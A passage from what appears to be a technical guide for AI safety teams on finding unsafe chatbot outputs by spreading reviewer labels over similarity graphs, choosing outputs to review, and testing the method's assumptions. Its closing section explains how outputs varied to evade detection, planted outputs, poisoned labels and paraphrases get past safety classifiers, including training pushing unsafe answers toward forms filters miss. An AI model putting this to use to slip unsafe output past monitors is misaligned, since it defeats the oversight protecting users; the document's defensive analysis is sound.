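Each label halves the path, so finding an edge where the label changes on a 16-edge path takes four labels. In the extended graph, the paths A–G–F and A–J–F both have two edges, so the algorithm could start with either G or J, whereas the expected-error rule prefers G. The algorithm would select both for labelling, then C and D. If C is unsafe and D is safe, these four labels identify every edge that joins opposite labels, and propagation can fill in B, E, H and I.

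Dasarathy and colleagues tested S2 on small graphs and counted the labels needed before every item on the boundary had been labelled. On 400 images of the digits 1 and 2, the boundary had 92 images. S2 needed 96.4 labels on average, the expected-error method needed 102.6, and a method that plans its choices without looking at labels needed 370.2. With the digits 4 and 9, 290 of the 400 images lay on the boundary, and both S2 and the expected-error method needed about that many labels. In a graph that often links safe outputs to unsafe ones, most of the pool can lie on the boundary, and no strategy can map it with few labels.

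The algorithm comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − ε, it finds the whole boundary if the budget is at least

log(1/(βε)) / log(1/(1 − β)) + m(⌈log₂ n⌉ − ⌈log₂ κ⌉) + |∂C|(⌈log₂ κ⌉ + 1)

Here n is the number of outputs, β is the share of the pool in the smallest connected group whose outputs all share a label, and m is the number of separate stretches of boundary. |∂C| is the number of outputs on the boundary, and κ measures how far apart the edges in one stretch are. The brackets mean rounding up. The first term is the number of outputs to label at random to reach every group. If the smallest unsafe group in the running example has 20 outputs, β is 0.0002, and the first term alone is about 57,600 labels for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, so the real number might be lower, but a team with 700 labels can't expect to find every boundary. It can still use the halving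 search inside one mixed group.

S2 also changes the graph as it runs, by deleting edges that cross the boundary. *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* adds connections instead. After each label, it adds shorter-range terms around the newly labelled item to the graph calculation, then recomputes the scores.

### Google's close pairs with opposite labels

In an August 2025 Google blog post about unsafe ads, Krause and Chang describe another way to find boundaries. A language model first labels a large set of ads as, for example, clickbait or benign. The system clusters the clickbait ads and the benign ads separately and looks for clusters that overlap. Within each overlap, it finds the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it favours those that cover more of the pool.

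The system uses a random part of the expert labels to train the model for the next round and the rest to measure how well the model agrees with the experts. The rounds stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves. In the tests, the model stopped improving before it reached that level of agreement, after five rounds on one task and six on the other.

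Krause and Chang compared models trained on about 250 to 450 expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the expert labels, the kappa of a model with 3.25 billion parameters rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters barely improved, rising from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and staying at 0.13 on the harder one.

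These results don't show how much the choice of pairs helped, because label quality changed at the same time. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.81 and 0.78. The share of unsafe ads also rose from about 5% to about 40%. The experiments didn't include experts labelling randomly chosen ads or crowd workers labelling the close pairs. Krause and Chang say they needed expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that label quality explains a good part of the gain.

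The evaluation ads also came from the close pairs. They are harder than ordinary ads, and they resemble the expert training set more than the crowd's, which may have favoured the expert-trained models. A safety team can still use the idea by looking for pairs of outputs that share a strong edge in its graph but get opposite labels from a model judge. Each pair needs two labels, which take four minutes in total.

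### Reading the highest scores

To find as many unsafe outputs as possible, the team can read the outputs with the highest propagated scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected number of unsafe outputs in a batch is the sum of its scores, so 20 outputs averaging 0.6 should contain about 12 unsafe ones. *Autodiscover* (2026), a system for screening research papers, has this as one of its selection rules, spreading relevance labels over a graph of similar papers and picking the unread paper with the highest predicted probability of being relevant.

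Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a Google system for finding ads that are acceptable on their own but offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. The system links ads with similar images and similar landing pages, then spreads labels from ads that people had judged offensive. Ads that score above a threshold serve as seeds for finding borderline pairs of searches and ads. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a smaller one.

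In a live test judged by another language model, the smaller model cut the display of offensive pairs by more than 80% compared with an older classifier. However, Kumar and colleagues changed the models as well as the training data and did not test the system without the graph, so the result shows that a large company found this kind of search worth running, but not how much the search contributed.

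Reading from the top can also waste labels on outputs that propagation would flag anyway. If reviewers have read five of twenty near-identical answers and found all five unsafe, reading the other fifteen will mostly confirm what the team already expects. The team would do better to flag those fifteen and look for another group. Reading only three answers is a bit risky, because if just 60% of a group were unsafe, three random picks would still all be unsafe 22% of the time, compared with 8% for five picks.

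### Avoiding redundant batches

*Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a page of MIT course notes, explains that active learning usually works in batches because retraining a large model after every label takes too much computation. Propagating labels takes seconds, so a team using a similarity graph could rescore the pool after each label. The team may still want batches so that several reviewers can work at once.

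A batch can be redundant even when every output in it is a good choice on its own. Suppose the team wants to read two outputs from the extended graph and ranks the outputs by expected errors removed. G comes first with 1.5, followed by H and I with 1.41 each, so the team would read G and H. But their whole group contains only 1.5 expected errors, and reading G removes all of them. Reading G and J instead would remove 2 expected errors.

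The team can avoid this by updating the ranking after choosing each output. This is easy with variance reduction, because the calculation doesn't depend on the reviewer's label. Once G is on the list, the variance that reading H would remove drops from 15.1 to 0.8. J stays at 5, so it becomes the next choice. A cruder rule is to allow only one or two outputs per cluster and to skip direct neighbours of outputs already in the batch.

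Published batch sizes vary widely. *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) lists earlier methods that used batches of 50, 150 and 2,280. A safety team with 600 labels left should stay near the small end. A batch of 20 takes one reviewer 40 minutes, and if the first few labels show that a group is safe, the team wastes few more before it can choose outputs from another group.

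### Confident mistakes

Most of these strategies rely on the current scores, so they tend to miss outputs whose scores are wrong but close to 0 or 1. Suppose a connected piece of the graph has 40 outputs, and the only labeled one is a safe refusal. Propagation gives the other 39 a score of 0. Their entropy is 0, they add nothing to the expected errors, and they come last in any search for high scores. If 20 of them are unsafe, reviewers will probably never find out. S2 would miss those 20 too, unless it chose one of them at random for review.

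Reserving some labels for randomly chosen outputs helps the team find large regions but not small ones. With 60 random labels, the team has a 70% chance of reaching a region that contains 2% of the pool, but only about a 1% chance of reaching a particular group of 20 outputs. Variance reduction helps somewhat because it doesn't use the scores, but once one output in a tight group has a label, the method assigns little uncertainty to the rest of the group.

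A better way to find small groups is to use evidence from outside the graph. The team can read outputs that its safety classifier flags but that have low propagated scores. Many will be false alarms, but an unsafe one may reveal a whole group that the graph had scored wrongly, and labelling it will immediately raise its neighbours' scores. Unsafe outputs that both the classifier and the graph miss will still go unread, which is one reason the team needs its audit sample.

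### When random choice does as well

In theory, choosing which outputs to label can save a great deal of work. MIT's notes give an idealised case in which the error after n labels falls in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ if the examples are chosen, but only in proportion to 1/n if they are random. Results on real text classification have been much less encouraging. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) concluded that active learning "performs unreliably". A strategy could work well for a particular model and task, but nobody could tell in advance which strategy would. Early comparisons with random sampling were a poor guide, because a strategy that was ahead at first could fall behind later.

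Ghose and Nguyen ran 350 combinations of dataset, classifier, strategy and batch size, three times each. Active learning did worse than random choice in 51.82% of their measurements, and on average it lowered the F1 score by 0.74%. Margin sampling, the best of their four strategies, still did worse than random 38% of the time. The main exception was RoBERTa, where they trained the whole model instead of using fixed embeddings. With RoBERTa, active learning did worse than random in only 7.71% of measurements, but the average gain was just 1%. The classifier and text representation mattered more than the strategy.

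Newer models haven't clearly changed this. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection while training language models to prefer better responses, with harmlessness as one of the goals. The strategy chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses that the model rated very differently. It gave little or no improvement over random pairs and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random selection. The study tested only one active strategy, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and all the labels came from other models.

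These results mostly concern how well a model performs after training on the chosen labels. They are a serious warning for a team building a filter, which should keep a randomly chosen training set of the same size for comparison. They are less relevant to finding unsafe outputs. In the social-media test of *SYNAPSE-G*, reading high-scoring comments found about twelve times as many rare comments as random reading would have. A search can be very useful for finding unsafe outputs even if the labels it produces are no better for training a classifier than labels on randomly chosen outputs.

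Ghose and Nguyen's tests also used far more labels than a small safety team has the budget for, up to 5,000 from a pool of 20,000. Results varied most when there were few labels, and active learning often did worse than random selection. Its gains became more reliable as labels were added, but they stayed small.

### Spending the remaining labels

If the team sets aside 60 labels for choosing its cut-off, it has 540 left, enough for 27 batches of 20. Since its main goal is to find unsafe outputs, it could divide each batch like this:

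- 12 outputs with the highest scores, at most two per cluster, leaving out groups it has already decided to flag
- 4 outputs that would remove the most expected errors, from a shortlist of 200
- 4 outputs that the classifier flags but that have low propagated scores

No study has tested this split, so the team should adjust it as results come in. Over 27 batches, reviewers would read 108 outputs on which the classifier and the graph disagree. If one in ten were unsafe, that would give about 11 seeds in areas where the graph had indicated no unsafe outputs.

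S2 stops only when the budget runs out, but Dasarathy and colleagues suggest holding back some random labels and stopping once the predictions match them well. This works poorly when only 1% of outputs are unsafe, because a held-back set of 100 labels would contain about one unsafe output, and a method that called everything safe would still match about 99 of the labels. Google's rule of stopping when the model's agreement with experts levels off is better suited to training a filter, if there are enough unsafe examples to measure agreement on.

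A team searching for unsafe outputs can look at how many it finds per batch. At two minutes per label, finding one unsafe output takes four minutes in a batch that is 50% unsafe and 40 minutes in one that is 5% unsafe. Random reading at 1% prevalence takes 200 minutes, so even the 5% batch is five times as efficient. It therefore makes sense to use the whole budget but change what reviewers read when a search stops finding unsafe outputs. If three batches of high-scoring outputs in a row contain nothing unsafe, probably less than 5% of what the strategy is selecting is unsafe. The rest of the pool could still contain hundreds of unsafe outputs, so the team should give the 12 places in each batch that went to high-scoring outputs to clusters nobody has read and to outputs the classifier flags.

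## What label spreading assumes and how to test it

Propagation gives a score to every output it can reach, even if the graph holds no information about safety. Spreading labels over random links would still produce scores between 0 and 1. Propagated scores are useful only if five assumptions roughly hold.

### The five assumptions

Smoothness means that neighbours usually share a label. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives a strict version, in which every item has the same true class as its k nearest neighbours. This condition gets harder to satisfy as k grows, but the paper's method needs only k = 2. A refusal breaks smoothness when its nearest neighbours are answers that provide what it refused to provide.

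*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) relaxes the condition by requiring items and their neighbours to share a label only with probability at least 1 − δ. At 1% prevalence, a pool can meet this requirement even when its similarity graph is useless for finding unsafe outputs. If the two nearest neighbours of every unsafe output in a pool of 100,000 are safe, the 1,000 unsafe outputs fail the original condition, as do perhaps 2,000 safe outputs that have an unsafe neighbour. The other 97,000 pass, so δ is only 3%.

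Under the cluster assumption, the boundaries between safe and unsafe outputs run through regions where data are sparse. Rigollet's *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* formalizes this by keeping the regions where data are denser than some level and assuming that each connected piece has one best label. A rule against "actionable detail" about picking locks could break this assumption if most answers fall somewhere between general remarks and full instructions, because the boundary would then run through the densest part of the range.

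Every kind of unsafe output also needs a seed close to it in the graph. If all the unsafe seeds concern hacking, answers that encourage an eating disorder will get their scores from nearby safe seeds, or get no score.

Label spreading assumes that reviewers labelled the seeds correctly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found label errors averaging 6.16% in 11 datasets built from well-known safety collections. Errors at that rate do the most damage to the rare class. If reviewers read 100 outputs, 10 of them unsafe, and mislabel safe and unsafe outputs at that same rate, they will label about 15 as unsafe, and five or six of those will actually be safe.

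Finally, label spreading assumes that the rule and the mix of outputs stay the same. A team breaks this assumption when it bans a kind of answer it used to allow or replaces the chatbot's model. Users who vary their prompts to evade detection can break several of the assumptions.

### When unlabelled outputs help

Singh, Nowak and Zhu worked out in *Unlabeled data* (2008) when unlabelled items improve predictions. They assume that the data form groups, and that the expected label changes smoothly within a group but can jump between groups. Someone who knew where each group ended could average the labels inside it without mixing in labels from the next, but someone with only a few labels has to guess the borders and makes mistakes near them.

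Unlabelled items can reveal the outlines if they are packed closely enough for the gaps to show. In a space with d dimensions and sides of length 1, n labelled items lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart and m unlabelled items roughly m^(−1/d) apart. What the unlabelled items add depends on the width of the gap between groups:

| Width of the gap | Do unlabelled items help? |
|---|---|
| Wider than n^(−1/d) | No, because the labelled items already show the gap |
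| Between m^(−1/d) and n^(−1/d) | Yes, because only the unlabelled items show it |
| Narrower than m^(−1/d) | No, because neither set shows it |

Groups that overlap can also be told apart if the overlap is wide enough, because the density of items jumps at its edges.

Knowing how the items are grouped can reduce error greatly. Suppose one group is mostly unsafe and another mostly safe, and the gap between them is too narrow for the labelled items to show. Someone who knows the groups only has to find the majority label in each, and the chance of getting that wrong falls exponentially as labels are added. With labels alone, the error falls no faster than n^(−1/d).

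In the running example, n is 700 and m is about 100,000. In one dimension, unlabelled outputs would help with any gap between about 0.00001 and 0.0014, so the widest such gap is more than 100 times the narrowest. In 10 dimensions, the range runs only from 0.32 to 0.52, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error rates that Singh and colleagues derive also assume far more than n^(2d) unlabelled items, or about 10^57 here. Real embeddings may vary in fewer directions than they have numbers, which would make the problem easier. The theory explains how unread outputs can help, but a team can't use it to predict how well propagation will work on its pool.

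### When they cannot help

Also in 2008, Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, showed that unlabelled data offers little without an assumption about the labels. Suppose a team arranges its outputs along a line by how much technical detail they contain, and every output past some unknown point is unsafe. The team knows exactly how the outputs are distributed, including every cluster and gap.

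If we stretch the crowded parts of the line and compress the sparse ones until the outputs are evenly spread, their order doesn't change, so the unsafe outputs still begin at a single point. The share of outputs between any two points doesn't change either, so a 1% error is still a 1% error. We can turn any smooth distribution into the same even one this way. Finding the boundary is therefore just as hard in a pool with clear clusters as in one without, unless the team assumes that boundaries tend to fall in the gaps between clusters.

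Knowing the distribution saves some labels, because the team can place its boundary so that half the outputs between the closest pair of opposite labels fall on each side. About 185 labels are then enough for 95% confidence that the error is below 1%, compared with 300 for a simple method that ignores the distribution. The saving approaches a factor of two as the team demands more confidence, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that for small errors no method can do much better. Their proof covers simple rules on a line, and they conjecture that something similar holds more generally. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about labelling a fixed pool, which is what propagation does.

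Clusters can mislead even when each contains only one label. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of two equal bell curves, one for safe outputs and one for unsafe outputs, with centres two standard deviations apart. Together they form a single hump, and the best boundary runs through its peak. In another example, where the curves have different widths, a boundary at the sparsest point makes about a quarter more errors than the best one.

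Even when the cluster assumption holds, the number of labels needed grows with the number of clusters. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, compared methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data with two simpler ones. One ignores the unlabelled items, and the other finds the clusters first and uses labels only to name them. They found that, for two round clusters of equal size, no combined method improves on the better of these by more than a constant factor. Combined methods still did better in some of their experiments on real data, so the constant can matter in practice.

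### The neighbour test

A graph's usefulness depends on how much more often it links outputs with the same label than outputs with opposite labels. *Optimal Exact Recovery in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2024) studies a model with two equal classes. In this model, the graph's contribution is proportional to (√a − √b)², where a and b are the scaled rates at which the graph links same-label and opposite-label pairs. It is zero when a and b are equal. If a is 9, cutting b from 4 to 1 makes the contribution four times as large.

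An obvious test is to count how many edges join outputs with the same label, but this is misleading when unsafe outputs are rare. At 1% prevalence, two randomly paired outputs have the same label with probability

0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802

A graph can therefore have 98.02% agreement and contain no information about safety.

A better test is to take unsafe outputs and measure what share of their neighbours are also unsafe. If the graph were unrelated to safety, the share would be about 1%, the same as in the whole pool. If an unsafe output has 10 neighbours and 4 are unsafe, the share is 40%, or 40 times the pool's rate. The chance of finding at least 4 unsafe outputs among 10 random ones is about 2 in a million.

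Edge agreement would barely change as a result of this. Suppose each of the 1,000 unsafe outputs has 4 unsafe neighbours out of 10. Their neighbour lists then contain 6,000 safe entries. If the lists of safe outputs contain about as many unsafe entries, about 12,000 of the million entries overall are mismatched. Agreement is then about 98.8%, less than one percentage point above the figure for random pairs.

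To run the test, the team can read three randomly chosen neighbours of each of 20 known unsafe outputs, which takes 60 labels or two hours. With a useless graph, they would find about one unsafe neighbour at most. If 40% of neighbours are unsafe, they would find about 24. The standard error on that share would be at least 6 percentage points, and more if results vary a lot between neighbourhoods. Early on, the team can do a rough check with six unsafe outputs and three neighbours of each. With a useless graph, two or more of those 18 neighbours would be unsafe only about 1.4% of the time.

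The team should start from unsafe outputs it found without the graph, for example through complaints or its classifier, because outputs found by following links from other unsafe outputs are bound to have unsafe neighbours. It should also compare the share of neighbours that are unsafe with the unsafe rate for the whole topic. If 30% of answers about medication are unsafe, and 40% of the neighbours of unsafe medication answers are unsafe, the links reflect little beyond the topic.

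### Testing reach, boundaries and clusters

To test whether propagation can find unsafe outputs that reviewers have already confirmed, the team holds out the labels of a fifth of its seeds, spreads the remaining labels, and checks how highly the held-out unsafe seeds rank. It does this five times, holding out each seed once. If 30 of 40 unsafe seeds rank in the top 1% of the pool, the success rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 87%. Recall for the whole pool is probably lower, because the seeds are the unsafe outputs that were easiest to find.

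Hiding random seeds doesn't test reach very well, because a hidden seed often has a near copy among the seeds that remain. A harder test is to hide every seed for one kind of harm, such as hacking. If all the hacking seeds fall to the bottom of the ranking when the team spreads the other labels, a kind of harm with no seeds would probably go unnoticed too. The team can also compare each hidden seed's label with its new score to decide which labels to double-check.

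The team can test the cluster assumption with the labels it already has. For each labelled output, it measures the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour. It then compares outputs that have a neighbour with the opposite label against outputs whose labelled neighbours all have the same label as they do. If the boundaries between labels run through sparse regions, the distances should be clearly larger in the first group.

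Cluster purity, the share of a cluster's outputs that have its most common label, shows whether the team can safely give the whole cluster one label. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a theory in which each cluster takes the majority label among its seeds, the outputs already labelled. If 80% of a cluster is unsafe, five random labels give the wrong majority about 6% of the time, and 15 do so about 0.4% of the time. Even with the correct majority, the fifth of the cluster that is safe would be labelled unsafe. If the cluster is half safe and half unsafe, more labels don't help.

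The standard error of a purity estimate p from r random labels is

√(p(1 − p) / r)

If 18 of 20 sampled outputs are unsafe, purity is 90% with a standard error of 6.7 points, and an exact 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. When every label is the same, the standard error formula gives zero, which is far too optimistic. Finding ten safe outputs in a sample of ten is still consistent with up to 26% of a large cluster being unsafe. If a cluster of 1,000 contains 20 unsafe outputs, ten random readings will miss all of them 82% of the time. Purity checks are therefore much better at confirming that a cluster is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

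The neighbour test can also compare two embeddings, starting from the same unsafe outputs in both graphs. With 12 outputs and three neighbours in each graph, it takes at most 72 labels. A difference between 40% and 25% would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a test this small can detect only a large difference. To save human labels, a model judge can make the first comparison by labelling all the neighbours in both graphs, since its mistakes will probably affect both about equally.

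### Labels that depend on a small detail

Embeddings often fail to capture the numbers that make an answer dangerous. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 synthetic questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 62% for numbers such as 0.5, but only 50.6% for three-digit whole numbers. The evidence is indirect, because the test matched questions to answers, while a similarity graph links answers to each other. It still suggests that a graph would have trouble separating a safe dose of 50 milligrams from a dangerous one of 500.

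Negation causes similar problems. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations and with other sentences that people had rated for similarity. When people rated the other sentence as roughly equivalent to the original, the embeddings still placed the original closer to its negation in 51.57% of cases. This happened in almost 23% of cases even when people rated the other sentence as nearly identical in meaning.

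Cao's remedy gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. For each position k in the embedding, it calculates how much that position adds to a sentence's similarity with a paraphrase, minus what it adds to the similarity with a negation. If v_k is the average difference, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

w_k = exp(a v_k) / Σ exp(a v_i)

where a controls how strongly the weights differ. Cao reports significant improvements on simple and complex negation tasks, and keeps the unweighted embedding for other tasks. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the embedding model further on examples written by a language model, and finds that varied examples matter more than a large number of them.

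A safety team can build a similar test for its own rule. The team writes 50 unsafe answers, then writes a paraphrase of each and a version made safe by changing one detail. It then counts how often the paraphrase is closer to the original in the embedding than the safe version is. This needs few reviewer labels because the writers choose the details that determine each label.

### Labels that depend on missing context

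Some labels depend on information that isn't in the text. A strict diet plan may be acceptable for a 40-year-old and dangerous for a 14-year-old, even if both users sent the same prompt and got the same response. The two outputs have identical embeddings, so changing the embedding model can't separate them. Removing duplicates before building the graph would merge them into one output.

If the company knows users' ages, the team can store the user's age group with each output and remove duplicates only within age groups. It could then remove the edges between groups, but this leaves each group with fewer seeds. Often the team will do better to have reviewers label whether the text is unsafe for minors, spread that label across all ages, and have a program apply it only to minors' accounts. If the user's age is unknown, reviewers can't account for it either, so the written rule should set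 a default.

Two reviewers can test how much context matters by labelling the same 50 outputs, one with the account information and one without. The outputs should be on topics where context is likely to matter, because 50 random outputs would probably include too few such cases.

### When the rule or the pool changes

A stricter rule can turn safe labels into unsafe ones, but not the reverse. If the team bans all advice on prescription doses, it needs to reread only the safe seeds that mention medication. If it loosens a rule, it needs to reread the unsafe seeds that the change covers. Until reviewers have reread those seeds, the team should remove them from the calculation, because one outdated label can affect the scores of all the outputs around it.

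Changes in the pool can be harder to notice. When outputs from a new model arrive, the team can measure how far each one is from its nearest old output, and compare those distances with the distances between old outputs and their nearest neighbours. Suppose 5% of old outputs are more than 0.6 from their nearest neighbour, but 30% of new outputs are that far from any old one. Then roughly a quarter of the new outputs are probably unlike any old output, and the team should treat them as unjudged.

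New outputs can also resemble labelled ones but need different labels. A new model might answer the same questions in similar words but get more doses wrong. To check for this, the team can repeat the neighbour test with old unsafe seeds and new neighbours. If the share of unsafe neighbours falls from 40% to 10%, the old seeds no longer reliably indicate how to label new outputs. The team should run the same check around some safe seeds on high-risk topics, where the new model might be more dangerous than the old one.

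### What to do when a test fails

If the neighbour test fails for most kinds of harm, the team should try another embedding first. Recomputing embeddings for 100,000 outputs takes no reviewing time, and the existing labels remain valid. If the graph mainly groups outputs by topic, it may help to embed summaries of the responses.

If the test fails for only some kinds of harm, the team can split the unsafe label into categories and test each one. The team can then use a different graph and cut-off for each category. Splitting alone doesn't improve the scores, because with the harmonic solution on a single graph, the category scores add up to exactly the score that a single unsafe label would give. The team can also separate the part of a label that spreads well from the part that doesn't. For medication, reviewers could label whether an answer gives a dose, propagation could find similar answers,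 and a program or a pharmacist could check the numbers.

The result also determines how the team can use the graph. A neighbour share of 40% makes the neighbours worth reading, since reviewers would find an unsafe output about every five minutes. But flagging them all as unsafe without reading them would be wrong 60% of the time. In the running example, about 19% of the outputs flagged by the classifier are unsafe, so a graph with a neighbour share of 5% isn't worth following even though it beats random reading.

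The team should stop spreading labels for a category if no embedding gives a neighbour share clearly above the rate for the topic, or if the label depends on context that nobody recorded. Toxicity may fail this test for some embeddings, since classical propagation did badly on it in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's test. Reviewers can still label individual outputs, but each label should count only for the output they read and its exact duplicates in the same context.

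## Why clustering fails on outputs varied to evade detection

A similarity graph helps because unsafe outputs tend to resemble one another. Adversarially varied outputs are unsafe outputs changed in form so that a detector doesn't group them with known unsafe ones. If a pool contains many of them, the graph is much less useful, and a better query strategy can't always compensate.

### Natural variety and chosen variation

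Ordinary differences in wording do little damage to clustering. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 279 open-ended questions from 18 language models, each of which answered every question 30 times. It measured the distance between two answers as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average distance was 0.101 between answers to the same question from the same model, 0.176 between answers to the same question from different models, and 0.895 between answers drawn at random from the whole collection.

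Formatting also had little effect. In a separate set of 500 pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.075 with similarity in length and −0.020 with similarity in the use of headings. The questions were general, and unsafe answers might vary more. Still, twenty users who ask for the same thing in their own words will usually get answers with similar embeddings.

Chosen variation differs from chance variation because it favours the forms that the detector misses. A user may notice which answers get blocked and adapt. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the forms an unsafe answer can take. If the form varies by chance, the filter misses about 5% of unsafe answers. But if a developer rewards a chatbot for answers that pass the filter, training can push the remaining unsafe answers towards the forms that the filter misses. The same filter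 may then miss most of them.

Tests on ordinary outputs will therefore be too optimistic. The neighbour test, for example, starts from unsafe outputs that someone has already found, so their form evidently didn't hide them. A team can expect outputs varied to evade detection if its filter's verdicts influence training or users have something to gain by getting past the filter.

### Scattering

Scattering means that unsafe outputs lie far from one another in the graph. If the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the running example form 10 pure clusters, 10 well-placed labels are enough to flag them all. But if they are 1,000 isolated nodes, each label flags only the output the reviewer read, so even a perfect strategy with 700 labels would leave 300 unsafe outputs in the pool.

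Scattered outputs are also harder to find. Suppose the team reads 700 randomly chosen outputs and flags every pure group in which it finds an unsafe one. The table shows how many of the 1,000 unsafe outputs the team would flag on average.

| Size of each unsafe group | Number of groups | Unsafe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 505 |
| 20 | 50 | 131 |
| 5 | 200 | 35 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 |

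Even if variation leaves the outputs in groups of 5 instead of 100, rather than isolating each one, it cuts the total by more than 90%. The team could lower the graph's minimum similarity to reconnect the scattered outputs, but in a pool that is 99% safe, most of the new edges would lead to safe outputs.

### Camouflage

Camouflage means that an unsafe output has mostly safe neighbours. Take the original six-node graph, with A labelled unsafe and F safe, and add an unsafe output G that has edges of weight 1 to E and F. (This G is unrelated to the one in the extended graph.) The averaging rule gives

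G = E / 2

E = (D + G) / 3

so E = 0.4D. Solving the rest as before gives these scores:

| B | C | D | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

G has the lowest score of the five, so any cut-off low enough to flag it would flag every other unread output too. Uncertainty sampling would choose it last, because its score is the furthest from 0.5. The expected-error rule would choose C before G, because reading C would remove 0.059 expected errors and reading G would remove only 0.011. Variance reduction ranks G third, but it would give G the same rank if G were safe.

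If a reviewer happened to read G, E's score would rise to 0.41 and D's to 0.24. If D and E are safe, labelling G correctly would make their scores less accurate.

Camouflage is in one way more dangerous than scattering, because a camouflaged output gets a confident but wrong score. Scattering leaves an output isolated and without a score, so the team can see that it is unjudged.

### Contamination

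Contamination changes the evidence used to classify an unsafe output without changing the output itself. Anyone who uses a public chatbot adds outputs to its pool. If the team treats user reports as labels, users can also influence the seeds.

Even when a reviewer labels a planted output correctly, the label can distort the scores of similar outputs, much as the safe label on C nearly halved B's score in the six-node example. Planted outputs can also make a cluster that contains unsafe outputs look safe. If 20 unsafe outputs share a cluster with 60 harmless ones and a reviewer labels five at random, most of the five labels will be safe about 90% of the time.

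Wrong labels do more damage when an attacker chooses them for that purpose. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) tested a graph classifier against two ways of choosing which labels to corrupt. The classifier's accuracy was 83% with clean labels, 76–77% with 5% of the labels corrupted, and 36–46% with 30% corrupted. The paper offers a defence, but by its own account no defence works in every attack setting.

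A team that generates its own pool and uses only its own reviewers' labels faces little risk of contamination. The risk grows when the team adds labels from user reports or from a model judge that reads text written by users.

### When no strategy beats random reading

Suppose U of the N outputs in a pool are unsafe, and nothing the team can observe, including the graph, the embeddings and the classifier's verdicts, gives any information about which ones. Then every set of U outputs is equally likely to be the unsafe set.

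The first output that a reviewer reads is then unsafe with probability U/N, whichever one the strategy picks. After k labels, u of them unsafe, each unread output is unsafe with probability

(U − u) / (N − k)

If the team knows U, it can work out from the labels how many unsafe outputs remain, but not which ones they are. Every unread output is equally likely to be unsafe, so it makes no difference which one the strategy picks at any step. After B labels, every strategy has found BU/N unsafe outputs on average, which is 7 for the 700 labels in the running example.

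In a real pool, this probably applies to only some of the unsafe outputs. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 look exactly like ordinary safe outputs. A good strategy will still find the other 600 much faster than random reading would. But random reading works better for the 400, because it finds one of them per 250 labels, or about every eight hours, while reviewers who read only high-scoring outputs may never see any.

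The argument fails once the team has even a weak signal of which outputs are unsafe. If a tenth of the pool comes from accounts with past violations, and that tenth contains half of the unsafe outputs, reviewers who read only from it will find five times as many unsafe outputs per output read as they would by reading at random. Most useful countermeasures use a signal that still works when the form of the outputs changes.

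### Rewording and negation

Embedding similarity often follows wording more closely than meaning. This helps explain both camouflage, where an unsafe answer may be placed near a safe one because they share most of their words, and scattering, where answers with the same unsafe content may be placed apart because they are worded differently.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that compares embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check caught none of 56 changes that altered the meaning. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The check's threshold was too loose, but no threshold would have raised its balanced accuracy above 0.58.

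The same audit suggests that some embeddings contain the information a safety team needs to tell a reversed instruction from a paraphrase, even though plain cosine similarity doesn't show it. This qualifies the common claim that embeddings can't represent negation. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase changes most of the words, so a simple comparison confuses the effect of changed meaning with the effect of changed wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with similar amounts of changed wording, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The best two of nine embedding set-ups separated reversals from paraphrases with ranking scores of 79% to 90%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are rough because the main test set has only 80 pairs.

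Safety classifiers are sensitive to wording too. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and ran six open safety classifiers on every version. Of the responses that a classifier confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. Less than 1% of the responses confidently scored as safe had a paraphrase scored as unsafe.

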